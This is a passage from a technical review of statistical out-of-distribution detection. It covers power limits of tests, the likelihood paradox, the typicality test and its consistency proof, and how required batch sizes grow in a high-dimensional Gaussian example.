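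Many standard tests lack this property. Grendár (2026), in *Detection coherence of tests*, defines a test's blind spot as the alternatives for which the quantity the test estimates has the same value as under the null hypothesis. Under mild conditions, power against these alternatives converges to a fixed value below 1 as the sample grows. For example, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test compares two samples by their ranks and estimates the AUROC, so its blind spot includes any difference that leaves the AUROC at 0.5, such as a change in the spread of a Gaussian. When one variance is 100 times the other and the two samples are the same size, the test's power at the usual 5 per cent level stays near 0.095.

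A detector that runs this test on a batch's scores can lose information both when it computes the scores and when it compares them. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids only the second loss, so it still misses the sign flip when applied to log-likelihoods.

Grendár's conclusion that tests with blind spots should be abandoned is too sweeping, because consistency only describes a test's power as the batch size grows without limit. For each Q, a pointwise consistent test reaches a power of 0.9 at some batch size, but that size may depend on Q. Uniform consistency requires the worst-case power over a class of alternatives to tend to 1, so a single batch size gives a power of at least 0.9 against all of them.

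No test is uniformly consistent against every Q other than P, because the total variation distance between batches of M inputs is at most M times the distance between single inputs. If TV(P, Q) is 0.0001, then 1,000 inputs can raise the power at most 0.1 above the false-alarm rate, and for any larger batch, some other Q is close enough to P that the same limit applies. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies a similar distinction between uniform and non-uniform guarantees for detectors learned from data. It shows that some OOD detection problems are learnable only in the non-uniform sense, and that several negative results become positive under this weaker definition. But when Q is unknown, we cannot use the weaker guarantee to determine a detector's power at a fixed batch size.

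### Spreading power over many directions

Excluding alternatives very close to P does not make a test uniformly good, because a distribution can differ from P in so many ways. *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests* (Janssen, 2000) shows that little power is available against each of them.

If Q differs only slightly from P, we can write its density as q(x) ≈ p(x)[1 + s·h(x)]. The direction h describes which inputs become more or less common, and the size s describes how strongly. We scale h so that its average under P is 0 and its average square is 1. Two directions are orthogonal if their product averages 0 under P. Let K = s√M, where M is the batch size. At α = 0.01, a test designed for a known direction has power of about Φ(K − 2.326), which is the formula from the Gaussian example with K in place of δ√M.

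Janssen proves that for any test and any set of orthogonal directions, when the differences are no larger than K,

sum over directions of (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of directions, so high power in some directions limits the power a test can have in others. At K = 2 and α = 0.01, a test aimed at one known direction has a power of 0.37. The right-hand side is then 0.53, so no test can have power above 0.31 in more than five orthogonal directions, and a test's average power over 1,000 orthogonal directions is at most 0.033. The bound holds in the large-sample limit, and Janssen also constructs a family of distributions on the real line for which it holds at every sample size.

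This does not contradict consistency, because for a fixed difference K grows in proportion to √M, and the budget grows exponentially with K². When K reaches 3.6, which is enough for a power of 0.9 in a known direction, the bound no longer rules out similar power in thousands of directions. Janssen describes near-flat power for differences that are only just detectable.

*Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) covers tests that must detect differences in every direction of a d-dimensional space. For the test with the best worst-case power, the difference needed to reach a given power at a fixed batch size M grows as d^(1/4). Because the required batch size grows as the inverse square of the difference, M must grow as √d to detect a difference of fixed size. Covering 10,000 times as many dimensions therefore takes about 100 times as many inputs.

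In the earlier paper, Janssen recommends finding out which directions a test is most sensitive to and choosing a test that suits the application. Even the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is consistent against every alternative on the real line, is mainly sensitive to shifts in the median.

### Testing uniformity over many categories

The same square root appears in uniformity testing, where each input falls into one of k categories with equal probability under P. Under Q, the probabilities are unequal, and their absolute differences from 1/k sum to at least ε. This sum is twice the total variation distance between P and Q. The log-likelihood under P is the same for every category, so it cannot distinguish Q from P. Paninski (2008), in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, showed that a batch of order √k/ε² is both necessary and sufficient to distinguish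 them reliably.

The test that achieves this counts coincidences, which are pairs of inputs that fall into the same category. As with the two coin tosses, coincidences are rarest when all categories are equally likely, so too many of them are evidence against P. A batch far smaller than k can contain enough coincidences for the test, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. Estimating the whole distribution would take many more than k inputs.

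To show that no test does much better, Paninski groups the categories into pairs. In each pair, a coin toss decides which category becomes more likely, by a fraction ε, while the other becomes less likely by the same amount. A detector that doesn't know the results of the tosses has little to look for except coincidences. The proof implies that, for some Q at distance ε,

power ≤ α + ½√(e^(M²ε⁴/k) − 1).

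With a million categories, ε = 0.5 and α = 0.01, a test on a batch of 1,000 inputs therefore has a worst-case power of at most 0.14.

The next table gives the batch sizes needed for a power of 0.9 at the same ε and α. If Q is known, the detector can count how many inputs fall into the categories that Q favours, and the batch size needed does not depend on k.

| Categories k | Q known | Q unknown: no test can do it with fewer than | Q unknown: counting matching pairs needs about |
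|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 480 | 2,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 4,800 | 21,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | 48,000 | 210,000 |

The last column is for paired alternatives. With a million categories, not knowing Q multiplies the required batch size by at least 96. Halving ε roughly quadruples the required batch size whether or not Q is known.

For data with many features, k becomes extremely large. If P makes 100 yes-or-no features independent and equally likely to be yes or no, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and a test that has to detect every alternative at ε = 0.5 needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ inputs. A test that looks only at single features and pairs of features has a manageable 5,050 directions to cover, but it misses any pattern that appears only in three or more features together.

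### Scores taken from classifiers

No detector can cover every direction well, so the choice of directions matters. Many OOD detectors use directions from a classifier that was trained to label inputs rather than to detect OOD ones. Feature-based methods measure how far an input's features, the values in the classifier's last hidden layer, lie from those of the training data. They often use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary together. Logit-based methods use the classifier's final outputs to measure how uncertain its label prediction is.

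Li, Lu and colleagues argue that neither quantity measures whether an input came from a different distribution. A classifier can be unsure about an in-distribution photograph because the photograph contains several familiar objects. It may also confidently label an unfamiliar object that has the features that separate the known classes.

A detector can have a blind spot that nobody deliberately constructed. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95 per cent accuracy, but when it was tested on dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell cats and dogs apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537.

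Logit-based scores did poorly too. In tests of 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, they missed more than 60 per cent of OOD images on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another missed over 95 per cent of the examples from a second collection, SNLI, so its power was no higher than its false-alarm rate. (SNLI poses the same task, however, so a user might prefer an answer to an alarm.)

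To estimate how much of the error better use of the features could remove, the team also trained a linear classifier on both in-distribution and OOD features, as a stand-in for the best possible feature-based method. Even with the largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, more than 5 per cent error remained on a difficult set of unfamiliar objects. They call this error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might remove some of it.

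Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required OOD examples, and the best directions for one OOD dataset worsened detection on others. Janssen's result describes the same trade-off in theory.

Training on examples of OOD data has a similar limit. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "OOD" class. The network learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice.

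They recommend that detectors estimate the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on q(x)/p(x), so estimating it requires assumptions about Q. Proposition 1 applies to the resulting score as it does to any other. Learning features without labels is not a general solution either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that such methods must fail when what they learn is independent of the labels that define the in-distribution data.

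With the right statistic, a detector can use a batch to find some of what these scores miss. Suppose the three classes are equally common and the network labels every dog "cat". The probability that five inputs are all labelled "cat" is 1/243 under P, so a test that counts labels would detect a batch of five dogs at α = 0.01. If the Mahalanobis distances were roughly Gaussian, a test that averages them would need about 750 dogs to reach a power of 0.9. The label-counting test would also reject a batch of five real cats. That is correct in the batch problem, where any Q other than P counts as OOD, but a user who only wants to detect unfamiliar animals would consider it a false alarm.

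## Likelihood and typicality scores averaged over a batch

The one-sided likelihood test and the typicality test both use a batch's average log-likelihood, but against some alternatives, increasing the batch size makes the likelihood test worse and the typicality test better.

### Entropy and the typical set

The negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), is large for improbable inputs. Its average over inputs drawn from P is the entropy of P, written H(P). For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, −log p is 0.105 for heads and 2.303 for tails (with natural logarithms), so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325.

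By the law of large numbers, the average negative log-likelihood of M independent draws from P approaches H(P) as M grows. The typical set contains the sequences for which the two are already close, within some tolerance ε:

| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H(P) | ≤ ε.

For any ε above zero, the probability that a batch from P belongs to this set tends to 1.

The most probable sequence usually lies outside the typical set. In 100 tosses of the coin, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.105 nats per toss and occurs about three times in 100,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for 13 per cent of all attempts.

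Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the likelihood paradox had the same cause. They illustrated this with a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on a uniform grey image, with variance 1 in each of d dimensions. A single image x is typical if ½|d − r²| ≤ ε, where r is its distance from the grey image. Typical images therefore lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d, which is 55 for a small colour photograph. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it. Similarly, a model trained on clothing photographs assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one.

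### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test that works with any model whose likelihood one can compute or approximate:

1. Average −log p over the training data, and call the result Ĥ.
2. Draw K batches of M inputs each, with replacement, from held-out in-distribution data.
3. For each of these bootstrap batches, compute the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and Ĥ.
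4. Set the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of the K differences, which aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.01.
5. When a new batch arrives, compute the same difference and reject the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

The first four steps take place before deployment, once for each batch size. The last step involves only computing the M likelihoods, summing them and making one comparison. Setting the threshold requires held-out data because a model usually gives its own training data slightly higher likelihoods than new data from the same source.

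Nalisnick and colleagues also tried estimating the entropy from images generated by the model, which seems closer to the theory, but the results were mostly worse. With a Glow model of clothing images, this version of the test detected no batches of NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces) at M = 25, whereas the version that used training data detected all of them. The team attributes this mainly to the wider spread of likelihoods among generated images. Another reason may be that the average for real in-distribution batches differs from the model's entropy. If it is higher by b, the threshold has to be larger than b, so the test also accepts any batch whose average is up to b below the entropy.

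The experiments used K = 50, which is too few for a 0.99 quantile. Depending on how the software interpolates, the threshold is either the largest of the 50 differences or a point between the two largest. Even if it is the largest, a new in-distribution batch exceeds it with probability of about 1/51, or 0.02, instead of the intended 0.01. The threshold also varies a lot between sets of draws, so the true false-alarm rate will be above 0.045 in about one run in ten.

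Nalisnick and colleagues report that a larger K made little difference, but they averaged their results over ten repetitions. This hides the variation between repetitions, which matters because a deployed detector has only one threshold. Drawing several thousand batches takes almost no extra compute, since the likelihoods of the held-out inputs are already known. For M = 1, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, skip the bootstrap and compute the statistic for every held-out input.

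### When averaging makes the likelihood test worse

The one-sided likelihood test rejects a batch when its average negative log-likelihood is too high. It fails on images of house numbers when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, because their negative log-likelihood is lower than that of CIFAR-10 images. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.105 for single house-number images with a recent flow. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variances, this corresponds to a standardised gap δ of −1.77, and the AUROC for a batch of M images is Φ(δ√(M/2)). Because δ is negative, the AUROC falls towards 0 as M grows.

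| M | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Two-sided power at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At M = 4, the one-sided test ranks an OOD batch as more likely to be OOD than an in-distribution batch only 0.6% of the time. The average now contains strong evidence that the batch is OOD, but it deviates in the direction that the test treats as in-distribution.

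The two-sided test also benefits from the same gap. Under the Gaussian assumption, a one-sided AUROC of A gives a two-sided AUROC of A² + (1 − A)², which is the same for A = 0.1 and A = 0.9. The assumption seems reasonable here, since the formula gives 0.81 for single images and Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.79. The predicted power of 0.47 at M = 2 is also close to the 0.42 that Nalisnick and colleagues found with a different flow, Glow.

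The one-sided test declines with batch size even if the scores aren't Gaussian. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply Chebyshev's inequality to the difference between the log-likelihoods of a random OOD input and a random in-distribution one. If this difference has a positive mean μ and variance σ², the one-sided AUROC is at most σ²/μ². Averaging over M independent inputs divides the variance by M, so the bound becomes σ²/(Mμ²). This approaches zero as M grows, even if the model assigns OOD data only slightly higher log-likelihoods on average.

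When OOD inputs do get lower likelihoods, a two-sided test is less powerful than a one-sided test. At α = 0.01 the critical value rises from 2.326 to 2.576 standard deviations, because half of the permitted false alarms now come from batches that look too likely. Reaching a power of 0.9 then takes about 14 per cent more inputs. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.9 also falls to 0.82. This matters for tabular data, where models seldom assign higher likelihoods to OOD data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) compared the two rules on single records and found that the typicality test did worse on every overall measure.

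### The absolute value of an average

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also affects what a typicality test detects in a batch, though it makes no difference for a single input. Nalisnick and colleagues average first, so an input with an unusually high likelihood can cancel one with an unusually low likelihood. *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2024) describes typicality tests with a formula that takes each input's absolute deviation before averaging.

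Suppose the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 under P. The next table shows the approximate batch size needed for a power of 0.9 at α = 0.01, when each test rejects large values.

| Change from P to Q | Absolute value of the average | Average of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 0.5, same spread | 60 | 530 |
| Same mean, spread doubles | never (power stays at 0.20) | 14 |
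| Same mean, spread halves | never (power near 0) | never (power near 0) |

A small shift in the mean makes some absolute deviations larger and others smaller. These changes nearly cancel in the average, so the second statistic needs about nine times as many inputs to detect the shift. A change in spread makes absolute deviations typically larger or smaller but leaves the mean deviation at zero, so the first statistic is little help in detecting it. If Q is more concentrated, the average absolute deviation is too small, which a test could detect by also rejecting small values.

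The original order is better when the mean is expected to move, and *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) uses the test with that expectation. A designer can run both, each at half the false-alarm rate, but even together they miss the sign flip of Zhang and colleagues.

### The experiments of 2019

Nalisnick and colleagues tested their method on the pairs of image datasets on which the likelihood paradox had been observed. They trained Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and used NotMNIST and MNIST (handwritten digits) as OOD data. They also trained Glow on three datasets of colour images. In each of ten repetitions, they used 5,000 images from the test split to set the threshold and divided another 5,000 into batches. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the typicality test rejected.

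| Model and training data | OOD data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
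| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

False-alarm rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.05. These were good results at the time, since the one-sided test fails on several pairs at any batch size. But most entries are close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to see how power grows.

Two rows have intermediate values that can be used to check the root-M rule, under which the gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, grows in proportion to √M. For Glow on NotMNIST, the power of 0.69 at M = 10 implies a δ of 0.97. From this, the rule predicts powers of 0.11 at M = 2 and 0.99 at M = 25, close to the measured 0.08 and 1.00.

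The rule works less well for the ImageNet model on CIFAR-10. A power of 0.20 at M = 10 implies a δ of 0.55, which gives a predicted power of 0.57 at M = 25, but the measured power is 0.74. Noise may explain part of the gap, since the 0.20 had a standard deviation of 0.06 across repetitions. If the power at M = 10 were one standard deviation higher, at 0.26, the rule would predict 0.68 at M = 25.

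A difference in spread could account for the rest. If the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images vary only three-quarters as much as those of ImageNet images, the averages of OOD batches cluster more tightly, so fewer of them cross the threshold when their mean is below it and more cross when their mean is above it. With δ = 0.61, this gives 0.01, 0.20 and 0.74, close to all three values in the row. The fit isn't strong evidence, because it uses two free parameters to match three numbers, but the explanation is plausible because ImageNet is more varied. A difference in spread could also explain why the power of Glow on MNIST jumped from 0.14 to 1.00 between M = 2 and M = 10, when the plain rule predicts 0.78 at M = 10.

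The VAE's results on MNIST show the opposite pattern. The power at M = 2 implies near-certain detection at M = 10, but the test still missed 4 per cent of batches at M = 25. A few digits with very low likelihoods could cause this by cancelling out the high likelihoods of the others in their batch.

Nalisnick and colleagues compared their typicality test with several others. Student's t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, did almost as well when they applied it to the log-likelihoods. On the ImageNet model, the t-test detected 18 per cent of CIFAR-10 batches at M = 10 and 72 per cent at M = 25. The similar performance is not surprising, because the typicality test is also a test of a mean. The bootstrap has the advantage of not assuming Gaussian averages, which matters most for very small batches.

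The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of log-likelihoods, detected 29 and 89 per cent of the same batches, so it found differences that the mean misses. At M = 2 it never rejected a batch in any experiment, probably because the usual large-sample approximation to its p-value can't fall below 0.01 with two inputs.

### Where the test failed

A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave NotMNIST letters almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing. The typicality test rejected 1 per cent of the letter batches at every batch size, fewer than the 3 to 5 per cent of clothing batches it wrongly rejected. The t-test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did no better. A kernel test that used more than the likelihood detected every batch of ten letters, so the letters were not hard to tell from clothing. The VAE's likelihoods also separated the two easily, so the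 failure was specific to the combination of model and data.

The second failure involved a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Even at M = 150, the test rejected only about 20 per cent of batches. This corresponds to a δ of about 0.14, so under the root-M rule a power of 0.9 would require batches of roughly 740 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the result unsurprising because, they say, CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have no classes in common. Moreover, CIFAR-100 would have to be the subset for the result to fit the exception in their consistency proof, which applies when the typical set of the OOD data lies inside that of the model. A simpler explanation is that both datasets consist of similar small photographs, to which the model assigns similar likelihoods on average.

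More images can't solve the third case. For a Glow trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA, the log-likelihoods of faces, CIFAR-10 images and CIFAR-100 images all peaked at nearly the same value. When the test statistic was computed for whole collections, the OOD images were closer to the training average than held-out faces were, so any threshold that accepts the faces also accepts the OOD images. The difference between P and Q is smaller here than the ordinary difference between training and held-out data.

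### What the consistency proof requires

Nalisnick and colleagues state that their test is consistent unless the typical set of Q is contained in that of P. Their proof starts correctly. As M grows, the average negative log-likelihood of an OOD batch approaches its mean under Q, so the test statistic approaches

| E_Q[−log p(x)] − H(P) |,

where E_Q is the average over inputs drawn from Q. They then argue that if this limit is zero, the typical set of Q must lie inside that of P. That step is wrong.

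Suppose that P produces three kinds of input, A half of the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. In bits, −log p is 1 for A and 2 for B and C, so H(P) is 1.5. Let Q produce A and B equally often and never C. The score is still 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the statistic tends to zero under Q, and the power equals the false-alarm rate for every M. But Q gives all sequences of A's and B's the same probability, so all of them are typical of Q, including a sequence of A's alone. Under P that sequence averages 1 bit, which puts it outside the typical set for any ε below 0.5. The typical set of Q is not contained in that of P, and yet the test is not consistent. (A test that rejects batches without any C detects this Q with certainty from 17 inputs, at a false-alarm rate below 0.01.)

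If the scores have finite variance, the correct condition for the test to be consistent is that the mean of −log p under Q differs from H(P), because the threshold shrinks as 1/√M while the difference stays fixed. This condition doesn't involve the typical set of Q. If the two are equal, power converges to a value that depends on the spread of the scores. In the table above, doubling the spread gave a power of 0.20. With a fitted model and Ĥ estimated from training data, the condition is that the model's average negative log-likelihood differs between OOD and in-distribution inputs.

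Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use a standard identity that shows when the means coincide:

E_Q[−log p(x)] = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q).

Here KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence with the roles of P and Q exchanged, the average of log [q(x)/p(x)] over inputs from Q. Subtracting H(P) gives a signed gap,

Δ = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

The divergence is never negative, but the difference in entropy can have either sign. If Q is much less varied than P, Δ is negative and the OOD inputs have higher likelihoods on average, even under a perfect model of P. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the high likelihoods of the house numbers this way. If the lower entropy exactly offsets the divergence, Δ is zero and the typicality test cannot tell Q from P. This happens in the example with three kinds of input, where KL(Q‖P) is 0.5 bits, H(Q) is 1 bit and H(P) is 1.5 bits.

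They criticise the typicality test on these grounds, because it accounts for the entropy of the in-distribution data but not that of the incoming batch. They also concede that entropy can't be the whole explanation. If P could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give it zero probability and Δ would be infinite, so errors in the fitted model must contribute.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) supports the entropy account with an experiment on Glow that used Gaussian noise as the OOD input. As the noise grew stronger, the AUROC of the one-sided test rose towards 1 for every training set. Stronger noise has higher entropy, but it also tends to lie further from any photograph, so the experiment doesn't separate the two terms.

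### Laine and Tomlin's bound

A proof of consistency doesn't say how quickly the misses disappear. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, tried to supply a rate. Their Theorem 1 considers a test that accepts a batch if it lies in the typical set of P with tolerance ε. It states that for M sufficiently large, the false-alarm rate is below ε, and the probability of missing a given Q is less than

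e^(−M[KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P) − 3ε]) + 3ε.

The theorem takes the largest value of this expression over all Q for which the divergence of P from Q is at least some d. By the identity above, the first three terms in the exponent together equal Δ, so the bound is e^(−M(Δ − 3ε)) + 3ε. This bound depends on Q only through the mean log-likelihood under Q.

When Δ is negative, the exponential exceeds 1 and grows with M, so the bound is uninformative, though the test may still work well. For Glow on house numbers, Δ is about −3,300 bits per image, which makes the bound enormous, yet the same kind of model detected every batch of ten house numbers. The proof does not use the fact that the typicality test also rejects batches that are too likely.

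The bound's largest value over all Q is always above 1, so it is never informative. For any P, the class in the theorem includes distributions that differ from P as much as one likes but have a Δ of zero or less, such as those that concentrate on the most probable inputs. This agrees with the test's blind spots, which no rate could remove.

Even for one Q with a positive Δ, the exponential e^(−MΔ) doesn't give the actual rate at which misses fall. For roughly Gaussian scores, misses fall as e^(−Mδ²/2), where δ is Δ divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The theorem doesn't include this standard deviation. If P is a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of −log p is about 7.1, so a Δ of 3.5 gives a δ of about 0.5. At M = 10, e^(−MΔ) is less than 10⁻¹⁵, but a typicality test with α = 0.01 misses 84 per cent of batches.

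The theorem remains true because of the added 3ε and the requirement that M be sufficiently large. For a fixed ε, the law of large numbers alone eventually brings the miss rate below 3ε whenever Δ is larger than ε. The bound is below 1 only if ε is less than a third, and in the 100-dimensional example the false-alarm rate falls below such an ε only once the batch has about 420 inputs. The theorem therefore shows that the test is consistent when Δ is large enough, but doesn't help in choosing a batch size.

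### Errors in the fitted model

The rest of Laine and Tomlin's paper deals with errors in the fitted model. Recent experiments by K and colleagues show how much these errors can matter. They ran a typicality test on five tabular datasets, drawing the reference samples from the trained model instead of using real data. Each experiment treated one class as in-distribution and another as OOD, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.05.

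| Batch size M | Power | False-alarm rate on samples from the model | False-alarm rate on real in-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

At M = 1,000, the test rejected 85 per cent of OOD batches but also 75 per cent of real in-distribution ones, because real data differ slightly from the model's samples. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, an error of about a tenth of a standard deviation in the mean log-likelihood is enough to cause this many false rejections. Setting both the centre and the threshold from real data, as in the 2019 experiments, avoids most of the problem.

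The slow rise in power is an average over very different cases. At M = 100 the power had a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.47, nearly the largest possible for values between 0 and 1 with that mean. The test must have detected some changes almost always and others almost never, depending on how far each change moved the mean score.

Laine and Tomlin studied the opposite error, in which a model accepts inputs that P would never produce. They built P from 20 well-separated Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and fitted five models of the same form to samples from it, each from a random starting point. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 clusters, so some of them had to cover several of P's clusters and the empty space between them. Between 93 and 96 per cent of samples from P were typical under each model, but only 34 to 43 per cent of samples from the models were typical under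 P.

Their remedy is to train several models and accept a batch only if it is typical under every one. This should help if the models make different mistakes. Of 5,000 samples drawn from the five models, 40 per cent were typical under all five, and 95 per cent of those were also typical under P.

The combined test reportedly still accepts 96.6 per cent of samples from P. This is inconsistent with the other reported figures, because a batch has to satisfy all five models and one of them alone accepted only 93.2 per cent. Unless the tolerance was changed, the combined false-alarm rate must lie between 7 and 27 per cent. A user could correct this rate by computing the largest of the five deviations for each bootstrap batch and setting one threshold for that maximum. The threshold would be higher, which would remove some of the gain from combining the models.

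Two further theorems are meant to show that the models' typical sets overlap inside that of P. The first requires a batch large enough for the typical set to have its usual properties, but it also sets an upper limit on the batch size. With five models and ε = 0.01, that limit is fewer than five inputs, while a distribution like the one in the experiment would need millions of inputs. Laine and Tomlin advise against using the theorems to choose ε or M. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiment, which tested only single inputs.

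An ensemble also reduces the range of distributions that the typicality test misses, because Q can go undetected only if it matches the expected mean under every model. How much this helps depends on how much the models disagree. They may disagree very little on images, since Lu and colleagues found that Glow and iGPT rank photographs by density in nearly the same order.

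## Growth rates compared in a Gaussian example

This example shows why some scores gain far more than others from a larger batch. Let P be the standard normal distribution in d = 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour photograph. Samples from P look like noise, but it is easy to calculate the batch size M at which a test reaches a power of 0.9 with a false-alarm rate of α = 0.01.

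The squared length of an input, ‖x‖², is the sum of its squared coordinates. The log-likelihood under P is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so the one-sided likelihood test and the typicality test both depend only on the batch's average squared length. Under P, ‖x‖² follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d and variance 2d, so its standard deviation is 78.4. With this many dimensions, the distribution is close to a Gaussian. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) gives the normal approximations behind most of the figures that follow.

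### A shift of the mean

Suppose Q has the same variances as P but its mean is a vector μ of length s = 3. If the shift is spread evenly, each coordinate moves by only 0.054 standard deviations.

**Likelihood-ratio test.** The log-ratio for one input is μ·x − s²/2. Its mean differs by s² between P and Q and its standard deviation is s, so the standardised gap δ is s. The formula for known alternatives then gives

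M = (2.326 + 1.282)²/s² = 13.0/s² = 1.45,

which rounds up to two inputs.

**Typicality test.** Under Q, ‖x‖² has mean d + s² and variance 2d + 4s². The mean rises by only 9, compared with a standard deviation of 78.4, so δ falls from 3 to 0.115. The test is two-sided, so its critical value is 2.576, and a power of 0.9 requires

s²√M = 2.576√(2d) + 1.282√(2d + 4s²) = 201.9 + 100.7.

This gives M ≈ 1,130. The one-sided likelihood test needs about 990.

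**Squared length of the batch mean.** This test averages the inputs themselves, coordinate by coordinate, and rejects if T = M‖x̄‖² is too large, where x̄ is the batch mean. Under P, each coordinate of √M·x̄ is a standard Gaussian variable, so T has mean d and variance 2d for every M. Under Q its mean is d + Ms² and its variance is 2d + 4Ms². The condition is now

Ms² = 2.326√(2d) + 1.282√(2d + 4Ms²).

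The solution is Ms² = 292, so the test needs 33 inputs.

The last two tests differ in whether they square before or after averaging. The shift raises the sum of the M squared lengths by Ms² on average, and it raises T by the same amount. But the sum contains the noise of all Md coordinates, with a standard deviation of √(2dM), whereas the noise in T is only √(2d). The ratio of signal to noise therefore grows as √M for the typicality test and as M for the squared-mean test. (Once Ms² is much larger than d, the extra variance under Q slows the second rate to √M as well.)

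The gain comes from comparing inputs with each other. Expanded, T contains the product x_i·x_j for every pair of inputs, and a shared shift makes these products positive on average. Paninski's coincidence test uses pairs of inputs in a similar way. With a single input there are no pairs, and T is ‖x‖².

For small shifts, the extra variance under Q hardly matters, and the required batch sizes are approximately

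- 13/s² for the likelihood-ratio test,
- 5.1√d/s² for the squared-mean test,
- 30d/s⁴ for the typicality test.

| Length of the shift, s | Likelihood ratio | Squared mean | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 33 | 1,130 |
| 1 | 14 | 292 | 91,000 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 3,240 | 11 million |

The fourth power appears because the average squared length changes by s², and the batch size needed to detect a small change grows as the inverse square of that change.

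These formulas assume that the total length of the shift stays fixed as d grows. If each coordinate instead moves by a fixed amount c, then s² = c²d, and the required number of inputs falls as 1/d for the likelihood-ratio and typicality tests and as 1/√d for the squared-mean test. Extra pixels therefore make detection harder only if they add noise without adding to the shift.

### The cost of not knowing the direction

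The likelihood-ratio test relies on knowing the direction of μ. Without that knowledge, the factor √d is unavoidable, as Janssen found for tests that must cover every direction. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that the squared-mean test succeeds with a batch of order √d/s² and that no test succeeds with a batch of smaller order. Ramdas and colleagues adapt a sharper result from Ingster and Suslina, which implies that the squared-mean test has the highest possible worst-case power over all shifts of a given length. At s = 3, then, about 33 inputs is the best that a test can guarantee when the direction is unknown.

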